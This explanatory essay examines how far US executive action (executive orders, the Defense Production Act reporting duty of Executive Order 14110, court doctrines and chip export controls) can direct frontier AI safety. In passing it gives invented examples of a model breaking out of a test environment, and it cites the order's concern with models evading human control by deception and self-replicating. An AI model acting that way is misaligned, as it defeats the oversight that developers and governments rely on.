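# How far governments can direct frontier AI safety measures through executive action

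## What executive action is and where its power comes from

Executive action is anything that a government's executive branch does on its own authority or under existing laws. Examples include presidential orders, agency letters to companies, the terms of government contracts and deals that officials negotiate with an industry. Executives use these means when the legislature has passed no law for a problem, as with artificial intelligence in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) found no federal agency with specific authority over what AI models can do. Presidents who wanted to influence AI have used statutes that Congress wrote for war production, trade and procurement.

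Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most of the companies that build them are American. The worry is that such a model could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon or help an intruder shut down a power grid. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) treats regulation on these grounds as a matter of national security. A government that agrees might want several safety measures from a developer. The examples here are invented.

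- Testing before release: biologists spend a month trying to get instructions for a pathogen out of the model, and the developer holds the release until it has closed the gaps they found.
- Incident reports: a developer tells a government office within three days that its model broke out of a test environment.
- Security: a developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on machines with no connection to the internet.
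- Limits on access: only security teams that the developer has vetted may use the version that is best at finding flaws in software.
- Outside audits: an independent firm inspects the developer's records to see whether the safety tests took place.

Frontier models are also dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military or security uses. The same skill at finding software flaws can help an engineer repair a program or an intruder break into it. The label matters in law because the Commerce Department already controls exports of dual-use goods, software and technology through a list of more than 3,000 items. Bullock and colleagues note that in 2024 the list included one narrow class of AI software, for training networks that analyse geospatial imagery. The department maintains the list, so it can add an item without a new statute.

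### The forms of executive action

An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines it, and it has legal effect only if the president can trace it to one of his powers, as Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), a Congressional Research Service report. An order on AI safety would therefore usually affect a developer indirectly. The president would tell the Commerce Department to act, and the department would use whatever statutory authority it has over the company. The White House budget office and the Justice Department's lawyers normally review drafts. That procedure dates to a 1962 order by President Kennedy, and presidents have skipped it without legal consequence.

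An agency rule binds every firm that fits a given description. It is the usual product of ordinary regulation and takes the longest to make.

The government can direct a single firm by letter without issuing a public rule. The important kind here is the is-informed letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, tells a company that it needs a licence for a specified export. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied export controls to a US company's own models.

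Contract conditions bind only those who want the government's business. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they were not legally required to join a union (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, 2024). A contractor could avoid this duty only by giving up the work. A president could in principle have agencies buy AI services only from developers who accept outside audits, and Bullock and colleagues thought it reasonably likely that the government would use funding conditions of this general sort.

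Agreements depend on consent, though the law can make consent more attractive. Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute for directing industry in the interest of national defence, companies that join a voluntary agreement with the president's approval gain a defence against antitrust suits. Developers could use such an agreement to adopt common safety standards, or even to set a pace for larger training runs. Rivals who coordinated in these ways without one would risk an antitrust case.

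The last form is prosecution and civil enforcement, which apply existing law to past conduct. Mark and Scher recount the case of an engineer whom prosecutors charged with unlawfully exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions. He argued that code is speech, but in 2008 a federal court in Arizona let the indictment stand. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices "unfair and deceptive practices", might pursue a developer that advertised safety tests it never ran.

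### How ordinary regulation works

All of these look quick beside the normal route. Suppose that Congress wanted developers to hold a licence before they release a frontier model. On Mark and Scher's account the work would go roughly like this:

1. Congress passes a statute that gives an agency power over the subject, with an intelligible standard to guide it.
2. The agency drafts a proposed rule and gathers evidence for each criterion. If the rule is significant, a White House office reviews the draft, for up to 90 days.
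3. The agency publishes the proposal and takes comments from the public for 30 to 60 days, or as long as 180 for a complicated rule.
4. The agency answers the comments, writes the final rule and sends it back to the White House for up to 90 days more.
5. The agency publishes the rule and enforces it, for instance by refusing licences.
6. A company that objects goes to court. The judges ask whether the statute allows the rule, and whether the agency was "arbitrary and capricious": whether, say, it ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave a reason that runs against its own evidence.

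If the agency wants to put the same questions to ten or more persons or companies, the Paperwork Reduction Act requires separate approval, which adds further delay. Mark and Scher estimate this delay at up to 208 days, but that figure leaves out the final sixty-day review, and the stages they list total 268 days. A licensing agency would have to repeat the process whenever it changed what it asks developers to report. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to exempt such an agency from much of this procedure for it to keep up with the models.

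These are mostly upper limits, and there are ways around them. Rules about military functions, foreign affairs functions or government contracts need no public comment. An agency may also skip the comment period for "good cause". Courts say they read this exception narrowly, but agencies use it often. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 government survey in which a third of federal rules came out without prior notice. The results in court vary. Judges accepted a 2003 rule, issued without comment, on the licences of pilots who posed a security risk. A district court blocked the COVID-19 mask mandate for public transport, in part because the health agency had misused the exception.

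A president who acts by order avoids most of the sequence. Much of it comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which applies to agencies but not directly to the president. Richards notes that anyone harmed by an order can usually sue the officials who carry it out, and a court can set their action aside if it conflicts with the governing statute. An order therefore saves time at the start, but the government still needs legal authority for what it does.

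### The Constitution and Congress

The president's power to take executive action has two sources. One is Article II of the Constitution, which vests the executive power in the president and makes him commander in chief. President Truman relied on it in 1948 to desegregate the armed forces, and a president could presumably rely on it today to set terms for the military's own use of AI. The other is authority that Congress has delegated to the executive by statute. Congress can take back that authority by passing a new law, but, as *Defining the President's constitutional powers to issue executive orders* from the National Constitution Center explains, it cannot directly revoke an order that rests on powers that belong to the president alone. The president needs a statute for most of what a government might want from a private AI developer, because Article II provides little authority there.

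The leading case on executive action without a statute behind it arose in 1952, during the Korean War, when President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He could instead have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to order the workers back for eighty days, but a Republican Congress had passed that law over his veto, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* set out a framework that courts still use, in which the president's power depends on what Congress has done.

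Take an imagined order: no company may release a frontier model until the Commerce Department has tested it.

In Jackson's first category, the president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. If a statute let the department license the release of AI models, the order would rest on the president's own powers plus all the powers Congress can delegate. A developer who sued would carry a heavy burden.

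In the second category, Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, so the president must rely on whatever independent authority he has. Jackson called this "a zone of twilight" and thought that outcomes in it would depend on "the imperatives of events" more than on abstract theory. Courts might be more willing to uphold the testing order in the month after a serious attack with a frontier model than in a quiet year, but the government's lawyers would still have to name a constitutional power that covers a private company's product launch.

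In the third category, the president acts against the will of Congress. If a statute let developers choose whether to submit models for testing, the order would contradict it, and presidential power would be "at its lowest ebb". The president would win only if Congress had no power over the matter. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had already provided several ways to obtain property or production and Truman had used none of them.

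It is debatable which category a real testing order would fall into. The founding statute of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards body, provides for standards and voluntary commitments but not for penalties. A developer could argue that Congress thereby chose a voluntary approach. The government would reply that Congress decided nothing about frontier models when it passed a general statute about industrial standards. The government's argument seems stronger, but it would only place the order in the "zone of twilight," where Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority.

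Truman's lawyers said that troops in Korea needed the steel, and the government would surely make a similar claim of military need in a dispute over AI. Jackson answered that commanding the army and navy does not make the president commander of the country's industries, and that he may not seize property without legal authority merely because the military finds it essential. By that reasoning, a president could not take over an AI model just because the Pentagon depends on it.

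### How courts read old statutes

Because legislative silence is such a weak legal basis for action, an administration will normally claim to be in the first category and cite an existing statute. The outcome then depends heavily on how broadly judges read the statute.

Until recently, courts had to accept an agency's view of an unclear statute if that view was permissible, even where the judges would have read the text differently. The Supreme Court established this rule in a 1984 decision known as *Chevron* and overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If the Commerce Department read the word "technology" in an old law to include remote access to a model, it would now need to have the best reading of the law, not just a defensible one. The department's technical knowledge can still persuade a court, especially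 if its view is careful and has stayed consistent over the years. And where Congress has plainly given an agency discretion, judges check only that the agency stays within the limits of that discretion. For example, one section of the Defense Production Act (DPA) allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as he deems necessary or appropriate to administer the act. The 2023 order that made developers report on their models relied on this wording.

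The major questions doctrine is another obstacle. When the executive claims a power of vast economic or political significance, particularly one that nobody had found in the statute before, courts look for clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine by name in 2022, when it refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency shift the country's power stations away from coal based on the phrase "best system of emission reduction". A year later it held that a power to "waive or modify" the rules of student aid did not cover cancelling $430 billion of debt.

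In February 2026, three justices of the U.S. Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine to the president's own orders in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency statute that lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, and six of the nine justices held that those words do not include a power to tax. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for three of the six, relied on the doctrine and refused to exempt emergency statutes from it. Justice Kagan and two colleagues thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The law professor Ronald Levin concludes in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine may matter less than it had seemed to, because nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that he would have decided differently without it, and Justice Barrett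 now describes it as plain statutory interpretation.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. Mark and Scher, writing before the tariff decision, had "no doubt" that a licensing scheme for models would raise a major question, given private investment in AI of more than $100 billion in 2024 alone. Levin's reading does not help a president much here, since the tariffs were unlawful under either approach. But the tariff opinions rely heavily on Congress's special control over taxes, and a duty to test a model is not a tax. A court would probably be most willing to uphold an order that uses a statute as earlier presidents used it, and least willing to uphold one that finds a general licensing power in a law about something else. Bullock and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in July 2024. Their short answer was "no" on whether existing powers could support a full system for tracking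 and licensing frontier models and their chips, but they discussed more than a dozen authorities that might each support a piece of it.

### Five questions for each instrument

The pieces differ a good deal in strength, and five questions bring out the differences.

1. Who must comply? A rule covers a whole industry, a letter one firm, and an agreement only those who sign.
2. Under what law? The answer settles where the instrument stands in Jackson's scheme and how hard a court will look at the statute.
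3. How fast does it work? A letter can take effect while a rule is still waiting for its first White House review.
4. With what court review? A company can challenge an agency's rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, but it may have little to bring before a judge if it signed an agreement of its own free will.
5. How easily can someone undo it? Executive orders do badly here, because any president may revoke a predecessor's. Clinton reversed Bush's 1992 order on union notices within a month of taking office, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in February 2001, and Obama reversed that one in January 2009, as the Congressional Research Service records. A developer who expects the same of an AI order has some reason to put off the expensive parts of complying with it.

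## Compulsory reporting under the 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Most of it gave tasks to federal agencies, but in section 4.2 Biden used the Defense Production Act to direct the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most capable models to report to the government. Commerce was collecting reports by the end of January 2024, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the duty lasted just under a year in practice.

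### Who had to report, and what

The duty applied to any company "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. The Federal Register (2023) defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and can be used in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, public health or the economy. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards.

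A developer can't know before training whether a model will turn out to be dangerous, so Biden also set numerical triggers. They applied until Commerce wrote its own:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations
- a computing cluster in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

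Developers had to report their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and what physical and digital security protected them. They had to submit the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and describe what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, developers had to report any tests they had run in areas including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and total computing power.

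Section 4.2 also covered foreigners who rent American computing power. Biden ordered Commerce to propose a rule requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyber attacks. He relied on the national emergency that President Obama had declared over foreign cyber attacks in 2015, rather than on the DPA.

### What Commerce did

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring companies to report, and it roughly met the deadline. According to the department's own social media posts, cited in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, the requirement was in place by 29 January 2024. When that memo came out, Commerce had not published a rule or any details of what it was asking companies to report.

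BIS proposed the rule in September 2024, after a pilot survey of developers earlier that year. It would have required companies above the thresholds to report every quarter, including on training runs planned for the following six months. BIS placed the requirement within its existing regulations on surveys of the defence industrial base, which bears on the legal dispute discussed below. It accepted comments until October and never issued a final rule.

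### How much is 10^26 operations?

A common estimate of the computation used to train a language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

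Meta trained the model with 38 per cent of the threshold amount of compute, so the general reporting requirement did not cover it, even though it was near the frontier of its day and anyone could download its weights.

OpenAI has not published such numbers for GPT-4, and xAI has not for Grok-3. The figures here are rough outside estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs.

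| Model | Public release | Training operations | Multiple of the relevant threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.38 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | around 4 × 10^26 | about 4 |
| ESM3 (proteins) | June 2024 | about 10^24 | about 10 (biological threshold) |

No general-purpose model released while the order stood is publicly known to have crossed 10^26 operations, but Grok-3 very likely crossed it in training during that time. xAI released the model four weeks after the revocation, but Elon Musk had announced in early January 2025 that pre-training, the longest stage, was complete. Since the duty covered ongoing and planned training, xAI should have been reporting on Grok-3 well before its release, but there is no public record of whether it did.

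ESM3 seems to have far exceeded the lower threshold for biological models. Its developer, the start-up EvolutionaryScale, published the number of operations used to train it.

The reporting threshold for computing clusters fits the threshold for models fairly well. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster that only just qualified, at 10^20 operations per second, would need 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform the 10^26 operations that make a model reportable. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that maximum, so training would take about 29 days. The report on the cluster would therefore give officials some warning that its owner could train a reportable model.

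Operation counts are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A developer with better data or methods can reach a given capability with less computation, so more models with dangerous capabilities will fall below a fixed threshold as methods improve. To address this, Biden directed the Commerce Department to regularly update the technical conditions for reporting.

### What a reporting duty could not do

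Section 4.2 required developers to report the results of tests but not to run them. If a developer's biologists had found that its new model gave usable help with a pathogen, the developer would have had to send the result to the Commerce Department and describe any fixes. It could then have released the model the next day, because the section didn't let the department delay a release, demand a repair or set a minimum standard of security for the model's weights. The government did its own testing through voluntary agreements between developers and the body now called CAISI.

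The penalty was also modest. Under section 705 of the DPA, a person who wilfully refuses to provide information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, although an executive might take the prison term seriously.

If another part of the DPA could be used to stop a release, it would most likely be Title I. It allows the president to make companies put government contracts ahead of other work, and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Bullock and colleagues outline two ways to build a partial licensing scheme on it. BIS could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that meet its conditions, or it could order developers that don't meet them to give priority to other work.

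They think either would be unprecedentedly aggressive and is unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the power over contracts for its traditional purpose, to get more masks and ventilators made. The statute is a further obstacle because it requires the president to find that the material in question is "scarce and critical" and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Advanced chips might meet that test. A finished model probably would not, since its developer can copy it at will.

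### Was the reporting duty lawful?

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups said from the start that Biden had interpreted the Defense Production Act too broadly. Nobody is known to have sued, so no court ruled on the question.

The argument is mostly about section 705, which entitles the president to obtain information for "the enforcement or administration" of the act and for studies of how well the US industrial base can support national defence.

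The fullest case against the order came from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) accepts that section 705 is broadly worded but argues that the rest of the act limits it. In her reading, the government must gather information to serve the act's purpose, which is to ensure that the country has the goods and services it needs for defence. She notes that Eisenhower used the act to stockpile minerals, Ford to speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump to obtain ventilators. AI was not in short supply in 2023, and in her view the reports looked more like preparation for future regulation than help with production. She also objects that Biden justified the order with worries about bias, lost jobs and labelling, which have little to do with defence.

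I find the last objection the weakest.

The passages about bias and jobs come from the order's opening policy statements. Section 4.2 itself cites national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure, which the Defense Production Act includes in its definition of "national defense". The tests listed in the section concern weapons and software flaws.

Mehra's historical argument is stronger, but most of her examples involve the powers to direct or finance production. BIS has long used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence, and in 2022 it completed a study of supply chains for information and communications technology. These surveys collect information without producing anything, and they fall under the second purpose, which she quotes but hardly discusses. BIS in effect relied on that purpose when it wrote the 2024 proposal into its survey regulations.

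Bullock and colleagues call the public objections to this use of the Defense Production Act "legally dubious". One objection was that the act concerns production, not restriction, but a duty to report restricts very little. Another was that AI is not a national emergency, but the president's authority under the act to secure critical components and technology, as Mehra quotes it, also applies in peacetime.

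They also have doubts. Earlier surveys covered an industry at a single point in time, while Biden's order called for reports on an "ongoing basis" with no end date. BIS had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. And when Congress renewed the Defense Production Act in 1992, the first President Bush said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business. The remark does not bind courts, but a challenger would surely quote it.

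Mehra also raises the major questions doctrine. Writing in January 2025, she thought it "not inconceivable" that courts would extend it to executive orders, and three justices did so in the tariff case a year later. But her evidence that the reporting duty was a major question is weak. She concedes that cost figures are not readily available, and relies on the likely expense of compliance and on the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024. Requiring quarterly reports from a handful of very rich companies has far less economic significance than cancelling $430 billion of student debt.

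The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mehra thinks a president could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Drawing on a 1996 appeals court decision about federal procurement, she would require such an order to have a clear "nexus" to defence, identify a specific threat, and tie its measures to a tangible defence need. Much of section 4.2 could probably be rewritten to meet these conditions. The questions about who holds the model weights and how well they are protected would fit easily, since a foreign intelligence service might steal the weights. A permanent duty to report every large training run, whatever the model is for, would be harder to justify.

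### Revocation

Trump repealed Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, as he had promised, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Order 14148 revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in total. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as his approach to reducing regulatory burdens and promoting AI innovation. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's 2023 order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

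A final rule would have been harder to remove, since Commerce would normally have had to repeat the rulemaking procedure to repeal it. BIS had only proposed the rule, so the new administration could leave it unfinished.

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), Sharece Thrower's study of executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013, found that presidents are more likely to revoke an order when they are ideologically distant from the president who issued it. Biden's AI order was vulnerable in this respect because his successor came from the other party and had campaigned against the order.

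The revocation left in force Section 705 and President Obama's 2012 order delegating its use to Commerce. The Trump administration could have used both when it wanted an early look at frontier models in June 2026, but Trump chose voluntary disclosure.

### The DPA in December 2026

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past forty years, the second in October and November 2025. Congress ended that lapse with an extension to 30 January 2026. In December 2025 it moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

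The next extension was shorter. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the DPA's expiry to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the resulting package of spending and extensions on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The DPA therefore appears to be in force until 11 December, and after that only if Congress acts again. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) treats another short extension, perhaps into January or March 2027, as one of the likelier outcomes for the authorities that expire that day.

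While the act is in force, a president could bring back compulsory reporting with a new order, or Commerce could survey developers under its existing authority. BIS still runs such surveys. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on barriers to 3D printing in the defence industry, according to Newsroom America.

A lapse in the Defense Production Act would make the government's power to demand information less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that outlive the expiry date, and section 705 is not among them. But section 705 itself entitles the president to information while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If a developer ignored a demand made during a lapse, both it and the government would therefore have a reasonable legal argument.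 The power to approve voluntary agreements between companies, along with the protection from antitrust suits those agreements provide, would survive a lapse.

H.R. 7688, a longer renewal now before Congress, would extend the act to 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. The bill would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That would make the chip-allocation scheme even harder to attempt, because a president would first have to declare an emergency.

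## Why executives have more room in foreign policy, and what chip export controls show

Critics attacked Biden's reporting requirement because it applied a defence statute to domestic companies. A president is in a stronger position with export controls because they apply to what leaves the country, Congress has given the Commerce Department wide power over them, and presidents tend to get their way more often in foreign affairs than domestic ones. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how large this foreign-affairs advantage is and where it comes from.

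### The two presidencies

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1966) argued in *The Two Presidencies* that US presidents have more power over defence and foreign policy than over domestic affairs. He thought a president's usual problem at home is getting Congress to support his programme, whereas in foreign policy he can almost always get that support and his main difficulty is finding a policy that works.

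His evidence was how often Congress enacted presidents' proposals between 1948 and 1964. *Toward a Broader Understanding of Presidential Power* (Canes-Wrone, Howell and Lewis, 2008) summarises the rates as 65 per cent for foreign policy and defence and 40 per cent for domestic policy. Wildavsky's own table separated defence, at about 73 per cent, from foreign policy, at about 59 per cent. He also claimed that no president who was serious and determined had failed on a major foreign issue in that period. The counts are crude because they give a treaty the same weight as a small change to foreign aid, and they leave out anything a president never proposed because he expected to lose.

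Later researchers looked for the same gap in roll-call votes, and most found it weak or confined to particular periods or parties. Sigelman found no gap in the votes from 1957 to 1978 that the magazine *Congressional Quarterly* had marked as most important. Zeidenstein extended the data to 1980 and found a gap only in the Senate and only for Republican presidents. Fleisher and Bond found one only on contested votes, under presidents whose party was in the minority. Cohen tracked the proposals in State of the Union addresses by decade from 1861 and found that the gap disappeared with the Johnson administration, at about the time Wildavsky was describing it. By 1989 Wildavsky had accepted much of this and called the two presidencies "time and culture bound", a product of the values that Americans shared about foreign policy in the 1950s.

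Roll-call votes are a doubtful measure, though. *Foreign Policy Votes and Presidential Support in Congress* (Mack, DeRouen and Lanoue, 2011) examines whether presidents choose which votes to take a position on. If they do, a high success rate may only mean that a president took positions on votes he was likely to win.

Canes-Wrone and her co-authors raise the more basic problem that if Congress hands foreign policy decisions to the president, the decisions where he is strongest never come to a vote. The 80th Congress (1947–48) passed 162 foreign policy laws, and the 104th (1995–96) passed 44. The remaining votes could show no gap even if the president's real advantage had grown.

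### Two tests that avoid the problem

Canes-Wrone and colleagues therefore looked at two kinds of decision that delegation cannot hide. The first was the annual budget, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. They compared what presidents requested for each agency with what Congress enacted, for the fiscal years 1969 to 2000, and scored each of 607 cases as

success = −| % change requested − % change enacted |

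If a president asks for 10 per cent more for an agency and Congress gives it 4 per cent more, the score is −6 points. A perfect score is zero. Foreign and defence agencies scored about 8 points better than domestic ones, after adjustment for war, the deficit and whether the president's party controlled Congress. For an agency with a $1 billion budget, that puts the outcome about $80 million closer to the president's request. Presidents had a similar advantage, less precisely estimated at 7 to 10 points, when their party held both chambers.

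The second test was the design of new agencies, where Congress and the president bargain openly over how much control he will have. The authors took 407 agencies created between 1946 and 2000 and counted four features that strengthen the president's hand:

- one administrator heads the agency, instead of a commission
- no law requires a balance of parties among its leaders
- the leaders have no fixed terms, so the president can dismiss them
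- it belongs to a cabinet department or the president's own executive office.

Other things being equal, foreign and defence agencies were 27 percentage points more likely to have all four. BIS also has all four. A single under secretary runs it inside the Commerce Department, while the Federal Trade Commission has five commissioners with fixed terms, no more than three from one party.

These results are better evidence than the roll calls, and they come from decades in which others had found no effect. But they still measure a president's strength against Congress, and neither test measures his strength against a chip company, which is what matters to the company.

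### Where the advantage comes from

Executives have more room in foreign policy partly because they have information that legislators lack. The executive branch runs the intelligence agencies and the embassies, and the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote of its "quasi-monopoly" over important facts. If BIS says that a trading firm in Singapore buys chips for a Chinese military laboratory, a senator has few ways to check, whereas the senator could check a Labor Department claim about wages in Ohio by calling employers there.

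A president can also act before Congress does. Alexander Hamilton argued in the 1790s that the president may create "an antecedent state of things" that Congress then has to take into account. Once a chip ban is in force, members of Congress who disliked it have to decide whether to reverse it after China has already reacted and American firms have already cancelled orders.

Members of Congress also have weaker reasons to fight the president over foreign policy. Voters give foreign affairs more weight when judging presidents than when judging members of Congress, and Wildavsky thought interest groups were thin and unstable in foreign policy. Congress has responded by delegating authority to the executive. Epstein and O'Halloran, whose work Canes-Wrone and colleagues cite, found that Congress gave the executive the most authority with the fewest constraints in foreign affairs and in space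 and technology. AI export controls belong to both fields.

The last source is the courts. Yates and Whitford found that the Supreme Court is more likely to defer to presidents on foreign policy than on domestic matters. Government lawyers like to cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), which was about export controls. In 1934 Congress authorised President Roosevelt to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, then at war with each other, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. He imposed one the same day. Prosecutors charged Curtiss-Wright, an aircraft maker, with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia, and the company argued that Congress had given the president too much discretion. The Court had struck down parts of a domestic recovery statute for that reason a year earlier, but it upheld the arms law. Justice George Sutherland called the president the "sole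 organ of the federal government in the field of international relations" and said that he needs a freedom in foreign affairs that he would not have in domestic ones.

Critics of the opinion have a good case. Sutherland took the "sole organ" phrase from an 1800 speech by John Marshall in the House of Representatives. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher has pointed out that Marshall was defending President Adams for carrying out an extradition treaty, not claiming that a president may set foreign policy alone. Justice Jackson noted in the steel case that Roosevelt had acted under a statute, so the Court in *Curtiss-Wright* did not need to decide what a president may do without one. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court declined to read *Curtiss-Wright* as granting unbounded power.

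The narrow reading is enough for export controls because a statute authorizes them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the president control exports of dual-use items, their later movement between foreign countries, and their transfer within a foreign country. Congress also exempted BIS's work under the act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so BIS can put a rule into force before taking comments, and companies can't bring the usual claim that a rule is arbitrary and capricious. They can still argue that BIS went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Relying on deference alone is risky for any administration, because the government lost the February 2026 tariff case even though tariffs concern foreign trade.

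### Where a chip sale stops being foreign policy

Dual-use technology makes it hard to treat foreign and domestic policy as separate subjects, as Wildavsky could. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, can sell the same chip to a data centre in Texas or Malaysia. Requiring a licence for the Malaysian sale is foreign policy, but it also affects the revenue of one of the largest US companies, the number of chips left for American buyers, and the price they pay.

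Export controls let a president use a foreign policy power to regulate what happens in an American workplace. Under the doctrine of deemed exports, an engineer who shows controlled chip technology to a Chinese colleague in a California office is treated as having exported it to China.

The overlap between foreign and domestic policy also works against the president. Canes-Wrone and colleagues observe that when members of Congress challenge a president's foreign policy, the dispute often has a domestic side, such as a military base or a weapons programme. The reasons for the president's advantage are weaker in these disputes, because members have their own information and organised interests have money at stake. If that is right, a president should find chip controls easy to issue but much harder to keep in the form he wants.

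### From the October 2022 rule to the AI Diffusion Rule

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that placed controls on advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and certain equipment for making them, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Exporters to China needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. Congress did not vote on the rule, and BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comments are collected. BIS said this rule and its successors were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips, or to make ones ["critical for military advantage"].

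Nvidia adapted within weeks. The rule covered chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, so the company slowed the links and sold the result in China under new names. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links and relied mainly on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × the length in bits of the numbers involved

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The new limits began at 4,800 for any chip and at 2,400 for chips above a certain density. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,370.

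BIS added further rules in December 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes their aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 in the last week of Biden's term, went much further and set up a worldwide licensing system. The United States and 18 allies would have faced almost no limits, and countries under a US arms embargo would have been shut out. Most other countries would have had a national quota, with an exemption for small orders. The figures below give these limits in H100 chips, along with a threshold that BIS adopted in November 2026.

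| Limit | Aggregate TPP | Roughly how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: quota for a typical middle-tier country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Diffusion Rule: small orders without a licence, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| November 2026 rule: computing power rented to Chinese and certain other companies, per data centre | 12 million | 760 |

The Diffusion Rule also created the first export control on AI models in general. Under a new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, a developer would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless it had already published them. Biden's reporting duty used the same number as its general threshold. A companion provision covered weights trained in another country on controlled American chips, and BIS attached security conditions to storing weights abroad. The entry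 did not affect releases inside the United States or sales of a model's answers over the internet to customers abroad.

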